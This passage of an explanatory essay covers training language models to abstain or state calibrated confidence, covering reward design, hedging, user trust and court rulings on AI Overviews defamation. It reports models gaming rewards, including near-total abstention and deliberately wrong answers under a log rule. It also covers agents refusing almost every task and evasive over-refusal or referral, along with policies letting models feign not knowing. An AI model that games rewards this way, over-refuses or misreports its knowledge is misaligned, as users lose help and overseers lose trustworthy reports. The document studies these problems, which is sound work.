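The model therefore does best by stating a confidence of q = p, which gives an average reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

Both parts of the formula are necessary. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made its calibration perfect but its accuracy zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that two standard confidence rewards led Qwen 3 4B to abstain on about 99% of mathematics problems, while a modified reward kept abstention below 1%.

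Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic rule can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. In a simple prediction game, a model trained with the logarithmic rule gave an invalid answer almost every time. The same rule did not cause a collapse on ordinary factual questions.

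The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, the team removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions. In the results, a lower calibration error is better, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
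| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests, binary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other tests, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy. On the unfamiliar tests, the model's calibration was much better than with the binary reward, but still poor. On SimpleQA, for example, the model answered only 12% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.34.

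Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 point for a correct answer, half a point for abstaining and none for an error. When they later made this model answer every question and state its confidence, its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.61, compared with RLCR's 0.69. They suggest that an abstention reward teaches a model only to judge whether its confidence is above one threshold. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on RLCR's combination of correctness and Brier score.

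Che and colleagues recommend this approach as a remedy for collapse. The model always reports its confidence, so it can't learn to abstain on every question, and a program can withhold low-confidence answers after training. The developer can also set different confidence cut-offs for different products.

### Training that encourages guessing

Ordinary post-training can instead push a model towards overconfidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and its scores serve as the reward. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for a bias towards confident answers by adding a random confidence score, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10, to identical responses. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the higher confidence score, whether the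 response was good or bad.

A model trained on these rewards can score higher by sounding sure. Language models trained this way stated higher confidence than their earlier versions, mostly near the top of the scale.

One of Leng and colleagues' remedies retrains the reward model to score good responses higher when they state high confidence and bad responses higher when they state low confidence. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, this reduced calibration error by 6.4 percentage points compared with standard training and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The other remedy removes the confidence score before grading, then raises the grade of a high-confidence response if it is better than the recent average and lowers it if it is worse.

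A reward based on correct answers can also discourage abstention if every training problem has an answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on 40,000 competition mathematics problems and then gave them unsolvable problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the problems in one such set before training and 8% afterwards.

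In one example, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The example omits the original problem's statement that the numbers start at 1, so there are many possible answers. But a model trained in the usual way made an unsupported assumption and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues reversed much of the damage by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined to answer 85% of the problems in the same test set, while its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed with this mix. It only learned to decline when unanswerable problems made up at least 30% of its training problems.

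About 13% of the altered problems the team checked were not properly unanswerable, so the training sometimes rewarded a model for declining a problem it could have solved. Every problem also came with an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The results don't show what a trained model would do without that instruction.

### Whether abstention carries over to other tasks

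Abstention learned on one set of short questions transfers to others. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, but the reward also reduced wrong answers on three other sets of factual questions. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. The version trained with R-Tuning transferred badly, saying "I don't know" to 91% of the same problems and solving only 2%.

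Fewer errors don't always make the trained model useful on a new task. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, the three-way reward reduced Llama's wrong answers from 65% to 16% when the model had no documents. But the trained model answered only 8% of the questions correctly, so always abstaining would still have given a better net score.

Learning to recognise unanswerable problems also seems to transfer between subjects. After training on unanswerable mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that declined more unanswerable questions on two tests not used in its training. The model matched or beat much larger models that had no such training.

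Users also need a model to answer factual questions that do have answers. Shi and colleagues checked whether learning to abstain hurt the model's performance on mathematics, but not on answerable factual questions. A model that had become reluctant to answer any factual question would also score 99% on the unanswerable ones.

Long answers are harder to train for. The experiments described here with a three-way reward all grade a single short answer. In a biography with thirty claims, the model may have low confidence in five. One reward for the whole text doesn't indicate which five to leave out, so training would need a checker that can grade each claim separately.

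A further difficulty is that agents, which carry out a task over many steps, can learn to refuse almost every time. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained models to search for information and to refuse when they could not find an answer. Supervised examples alone left the refusal rate at around 10–13%. In reinforcement learning from scratch, a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing led to refusal 99.9% of the time. An agent that has not yet learned to search well seldom earns the reward for a correct answer, so refusing can be the easiest behavior to learn, even for a tiny guaranteed reward.

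## Abstention as a designed feature, and what it costs

Training can push a model towards refusing almost everything or almost nothing. So a company that builds a product on a model must decide how sure the model should be before it answers, and what it should do when it isn't. Saying "I don't know" is only one option, and every alternative has a drawback for someone.

### Six responses to one question

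Suppose a user asks when the public library in Milford opened. Several towns have that name. The model's best guess, for the Milford it takes the user to mean, is 1897, and the guess has a 60% chance of being right. (The details are invented.) The model could respond in at least six ways:

| Response | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I don't know." | The user loses a guess that was probably right |
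| Partial answer | "In the 1890s, but I don't know the exact year." | It may be too vague to use |
| Marked guess | "I think it was 1897, but I'm not sure." | It is wrong 40% of the time, and the user may ignore the warning |
| Clarifying question | "Which Milford do you mean?" | The user has to reply, and the model may still not know |
| Search | The model looks up the date and names its source | It takes time and computing power, and the source may be wrong |
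| Referral | "The library's staff should have the date." | The user has to do the work |

A partial answer is often a good choice because a broad claim is more likely to be true than a narrow one. A model that is 60% sure of 1897 might be 90% sure of the 1890s.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, works through many cases of this kind. In the October 2025 version, the preferred response depends on what a wrong assumption would cost compared with the user's time:

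- Asked about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester. Asking first would waste the user's time.
- Asked for the roster of "the giants", it should ask which of three teams the user means, unless it already knows which one the user supports.
- Shown a blurry photo of a pill bottle, it should ask for the name of the medicine. Guessing ibuprofen breaks the rules, and so does a flat "I can't answer that."
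- Asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, it should give a round figure such as "over 100". A precise 127 would suggest knowledge it doesn't have.
- Asked to compute a cryptographic hash it has not memorised, it should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can compute it.

A bare refusal is rarely the preferred response in these examples. On a hard mathematics problem, OpenAI treats "This question is too hard for me" as a violation, but treats trying several approaches and then admitting failure as only a minor issue. The document also tells models to leave out any uncertain detail that the answer doesn't need, a form of abstention the user never notices.

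### Answering with a matching hedge

The marked guess has the most developed argument behind it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a strict choice between answering and abstaining wastes too many right answers. Their argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. A model that is 60% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 60 right is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't discriminate between the right answers and the wrong ones. Abstaining on all 100 would avoid 40 wrong answers and withhold 60 right ones.

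Yona and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many right answers are lost to abstention. They generated data to match a calibration plot from the Apple study, for a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. They found that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

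Here is what those losses mean for 100 questions, if the error rate is a share of all the questions asked:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 75 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| 5% wrong, AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 31 |
| 5% wrong, AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 49 |
| 5% wrong, AUROC 0.95 | over 71 | 5 | under 24 | over 66 |

In the second row, strict abstention lowers the net score. It beats answering everything only if 36 − 5L is greater than 75 − 25L, which means the loss from a wrong answer must be more than about twice the gain from a right one. If a user loses less than that from an error, the model that answers everything is better.

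The 52% figure comes from simulated data. Real models have lost a smaller share of their right answers, although their targets were less strict. On SimpleQA, the four models lost between 8% and 27% of their right answers to the check that compares two independent answers. GPT-5-mini appears to have lost about 27% through its own abstentions on the same questions.

Yona and colleagues propose that models give these doubtful answers with wording that matches the doubt, which they call faithful uncertainty. It compares two quantities:

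- Intrinsic uncertainty is high when the model is likely to give a conflicting answer if someone asks again.
- Linguistic uncertainty is the amount of doubt that the wording of the response expresses.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, had already defined a measure of this, based on the gap between the model's confidence in an assertion and the decisiveness of its wording, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If 60% of the model's sampled answers give 1897 for the library, its confidence is 0.6. A flat "It opened in 1897" has a decisiveness of 1, so the gap is 0.4. If readers take "It probably opened in 1897" to mean a chance of about 65%, the gap is 0.05. The leading models of 2024 did badly by this measure because they usually sounded sure even when their confidence was low.

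Faithfulness should be easier to achieve than perfect discrimination, because the model only has to match its words to its own confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. But a model that repeats a common misconception in every sample has no intrinsic uncertainty about it, so it would faithfully state the falsehood as fact. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can correct them.

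They also redefine hallucination as a confident error, so a false answer with a suitable hedge no longer counts as one. This is close to the usual idea of a falsehood presented as fact, but it creates a loophole. A company could lower its hallucination rate by adding "I think" to every sentence, without reducing the number of wrong answers. Yona and colleagues reject uniform hedging because users can't tell from it which answers to doubt. They warn that a model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, so a test has to check that the hedges match the model's actual confidence.

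Teaching a model the right hedges from fixed examples has the same weakness as R-Tuning, because the correct wording changes as the model learns. The model also needs to identify why it is unsure, since users should react differently to "It depends on what you meant" than to "I don't recall." *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports a training method that works across several models and tasks and lets developers adapt the wording to cultures that express doubt differently.

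The same signal could control web search. A model that can detect its own uncertainty can search for the library's opening date but answer from memory when someone asks for the capital of France. Yona and colleagues point out that current search agents lack this ability and search too often. Tests that grade only the final answer don't penalise unnecessary searches.

### When a marked guess beats silence

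The *Model Spec* ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Since a hedged wrong answer is worse than no answer, a hedged guess is worth giving only if it is likely enough to be right.

OpenAI assigns no numbers to the outcomes, but with invented values of 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −2, an answer with probability p of being right has these expected scores:

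- Stated flatly, it scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2.
- With a hedge, it scores 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.3p − 0.5.
- Saying "I don't know" scores 0.

The hedged answer scores higher than abstaining when p is above about 38%, and the flat answer scores higher than the hedged one when p is above about 88%. The library guess, at 60%, falls between the two, scoring 0.28 with a hedge and −0.2 without one. If the model could only answer flatly or abstain, the threshold would be 67% and it would have to withhold the guess. Allowing hedges therefore saves some useful guesses and adds a warning to some answers that the model would otherwise have stated too confidently.

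These limits depend on how users treat a hedged answer. If they ignore the warning, a hedged wrong answer does as much harm as a confident one, and the middle range disappears.

### Who sets the threshold

Three parties can influence how sure a model must be before it answers. The developer does so in training, before knowing how a particular customer will use the model. A business that builds a product on the model can add standing instructions or a separate program that withholds doubtful answers. The user can ask the model for its best guess or ask it to be careful.

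Each of them knows something the others don't. Take a trivia app and a tool that tells hospital staff how much of a drug to give. The numbers below are invented, and they use the rule that the threshold rises with the cost of an error:

| | Trivia app | Drug dosage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | −0.5 | −99 |
| Best alternative | "I don't know", worth 0 | Referral to a pharmacist, worth 0.9 |
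| Answer only if p is above | 33% | 99.9% |
| Expected score at p = 60% | 0.4 | −39 |
| Expected score at p = 98% | 0.97 | −1 |

Even 98% confidence is far too low for the dosage tool, because staff would receive about 20 wrong doses over 1,000 questions answered at that level. If abstaining were worth nothing, the threshold would be 99%, but it should be higher still when the tool can refer staff to a pharmacist who reliably provides the right dose. In the trivia app, a referral to a librarian would be of little value to users.

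A developer who sets the same confidence threshold for a trivia app and a dosage tool will make the app abstain too often or the tool dangerous. The business deploying each product can choose better, although it can't always foresee what a user wants, since someone who asks about a dose may be writing a novel.

OpenAI's rules reflect this division. They have five levels of authority, listed in the *Model Release Notes* from highest to lowest as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. The section on expressing uncertainty is a Guideline, so a business or a user can change the default. For example, the model normally expresses doubt in ordinary words and gives percentages only if asked. Under the rules, the model should be more cautious when an error could cause serious harm, but the business must still ensure that its product follows the rules.

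Telling a model to abstain below a confidence threshold may not be enough, because models often apply stated thresholds badly. For drug doses, a safer design is to look up each dose in an official reference and block any answer that the reference doesn't confirm. The model still words the answer, but the threshold applies to the database match instead of the model's confidence.

A model can also misuse referral to avoid helping. In OpenAI's example, a user gets dizzy and can't see when standing up too quickly. The model should explain that a sudden drop in blood pressure is the typical cause, mention others, and say when to consult a doctor. Saying "You have orthostatic hypotension" is a violation because it is a diagnosis. In a similar example about shares, the model also commits a violation if it says only that it isn't a licensed adviser and that the decision depends on the user's goals.

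### The cost of abstaining too often

Over-abstention, or declining questions the model could have answered correctly, is hard for users to detect. They can check and report a wrong answer, but they can't tell from "I don't know" whether the model would have been right. To measure over-abstention, researchers have to make the model guess after it declines, as Zong and colleagues did, or rerun the same questions with no penalty for errors.

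Yona and colleagues warn that a model tuned to refuse questions about obscure facts often becomes evasive about well-known ones, or less helpful with reasoning, programming and creative work. The version of Llama that declined 91% of school mathematics problems after training on factual questions is an extreme case. Yona and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting fewer hallucinations also report how much help the model stopped giving, and plot the full range of trade-offs instead of a single favourable point. Otherwise, a method that only makes a model refuse more often can seem to have improved its knowledge.

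A single threshold can also treat subjects and languages unequally. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions about both film and botany, but its average confidence is 80% for film and 60% for botany. If its confidence in each answer is close to the average for that subject, a 75% threshold lets through all the film answers and none of the botany answers, although both sets are equally reliable. The same can happen between English and a language with less training text. There is some reason to expect such differences, because confidence signals that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia worked much less well on other tasks.

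Even with perfect confidence estimates, people who ask about thinly documented places or in less common languages would get more refusals, because the model would be right less often. Refusing is more honest than inventing answers, but these people still get a worse product. A company could set a separate confidence cut-off for each subject and language, but it would need test questions with reliable answers for each one, and those are hardest to collect where written sources are scarce.

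### When "I don't know" is not true

A model may say it doesn't know something when it does. In some cases this is deliberate policy. The *Model Spec* permits it when a straight answer or an open refusal would reveal protected information:

- A business may tell its chatbot, "Fred", to conceal that it runs on GPT-4. If a user asks, the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" complies with the rules.
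- A user may describe steps for mixing chemicals in order to confirm a recipe for a weapon. The model can reply that it isn't aware of any such application.

A refusal can itself give information away. If a model refuses only when a guess is correct, an attacker can find a secret by guessing repeatedly. OpenAI regards these cases as a last resort and expects them to be very rare in normal use. In general, it prefers refusing to answer to misleading the user by omission.

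These policies still make "I don't know" less informative. The Fred reply has the same form as an honest abstention, and a grader who sees only the text cannot tell them apart. Rewarding abstention could unintentionally cause a similar problem, since a model might learn to decline questions it could answer with more work.

Asking for a best guess after each abstention can reveal some cases where a model is withholding knowledge, because its guesses will be right far more often than its stated uncertainty implies. But a model instructed to conceal something may also give a false guess, so the method works only when nothing in the prompt or the training favours concealment. A test that reads the model's internal activity avoids that weakness in principle, but such tests can transfer badly from one type of statement to another, as Naboulsi's probes did.

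### Would users leave?

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, made the best-known commercial case against rewarding abstention. In a September 2025 article for *The Conversation*, he argued that people are used to getting confident answers to almost any question and would abandon a chatbot that often said it didn't know. He also argued that the extra computing needed to measure uncertainty would be too expensive for a consumer product. He accepted that it can be worth paying for in fields such as medicine, where an error can cost far more.

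Experiments on how people respond to expressed doubt support part of the first claim. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had people answer medical questions using an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants were less confident in the system and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

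Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's own confidence, people judged more accurately whether its answers were right.

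Hedging therefore made people trust the system less but helped them make better decisions. A company that mainly wants people to like its product has a reason to avoid hedging, while a hospital has a reason to want it. Neither experiment tested Xing's prediction about whether people would stop using a chatbot after weeks of hedged answers. Participants also couldn't switch to a more confident competitor.

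OpenAI's product decisions provide some support for Xing. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to make answers more accurate and to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. OpenAI says the update reflected user feedback. The change doesn't show that users object to honest abstention, because they can dislike needless caveats and still welcome a warning about a doubtful fact. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the *Model Spec* and clarified how models should handle false premises.

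Since Xing wrote, companies have released models that guess much less. Gemini 4 Argon, with its hallucination rate of 4%, is the clearest example. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience is at most about 65%, so at least a third of its responses there must have been abstentions or only partly correct. The benchmark consists of difficult questions without web search, so someone who mostly asks for recipes, emails and help with a spreadsheet would rarely see an abstention. The release of such models refutes the idea that no large company would take the risk, but it doesn't show how users reacted.

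Xing's second claim depends on how a company measures uncertainty. Sampling 50 answers to each question, as in the Apple study, means generating roughly 50 times as much text. The two-answer check roughly doubles the work. A probe can read activity the model already computes while writing a single answer, and a model trained to abstain needs no separate measurement at all. A short "I don't know" also takes less computation than a long invented answer. Cost is therefore a strong objection to repeated sampling but a weak one to the other methods.

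Speed is a more persistent problem. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. A model that double-checks every answer would lose some of those users, even if the computing were free. Checking only low-confidence answers could limit the delay, but that requires a confidence signal that is quick to compute.

### Legal liability

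Liability gives companies another reason to avoid confident errors, because they can be made to pay for harm to people who never used the product. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), on the University of Oxford's law blog, describes the summaries' false claims that a publisher ran subscription scams and operated under changing names. The court issued an interim injunction (case 26 O 869/26).

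According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, two publishing companies from the same media group brought the case, and the court heard it on 23 April. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), from the broadcaster DW, confirms the decision but dates it to Friday 12 June, about two weeks after the date in the legal accounts.

German law had treated search engines mainly as intermediaries with limited liability for showing other people's content. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) explains that the Munich court distinguished AI Overviews from a list of search results because they produce new text only loosely based on the sources. The court also rejected Google's argument that people can check the sources. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*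 adds that the sources cited in the summary did not support its accusations. Google must pay 80% of the legal costs and faces fines of up to $285,000 if it keeps spreading the false statements.

Google said that it would appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Reuters).

A second German court ruled against Google later in 2026, on a different legal basis. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes the case of a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital. When someone searched for his name and the German word for "suspended from duty", Google's AI Mode reported that he had been suspended, convicted of a crime, and involved in several employment lawsuits. All of this concerned a different former professor. The doctor wrote to Google on 28 August, the day he found out,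 but Google declined to act. A lawyer's warning in September also failed, so he went to court.

The regional court in Aachen prohibited the statements in an interim injunction. It held Google responsible as a *Störer*, a term in German law for someone who contributes to a violation without committing it directly. The court in Munich instead treated the text as Google's own.

Abstaining would have avoided both cases, since a system that says nothing about a person can't defame them. Such liability also covers harm that user feedback misses. The person who searched for the doctor may have been satisfied with a detailed and confident answer, while the doctor was the one harmed. A company that judges its product only by what users like has no reason to count that harm until a court makes it pay damages.

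But these rulings give Google a reason to prevent only defamatory errors, and inventing a library's opening date defames nobody. Both orders prohibit particular statements, so a company can comply by blocking them one at a time after a complaint. That requires a filter and faster handling of complaints, and the model can go on guessing about everyone else. Sometimes the penalty falls on the user instead, as when a court fined the lawyers who had submitted invented cases.

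Liability may also lead companies to prefer a model that stays silent over one that offers a guess and says it is unsure. "This publisher might be running subscription scams, but I'm not sure" could honestly report a model's confidence and still ruin the publisher's reputation. A company worried about lawsuits might stop its model from discussing any accusations against named people, including accurate ones that a user has good reason to look up, such as a financial adviser's fraud conviction. That would reduce defamation, but the model would abstain too often.
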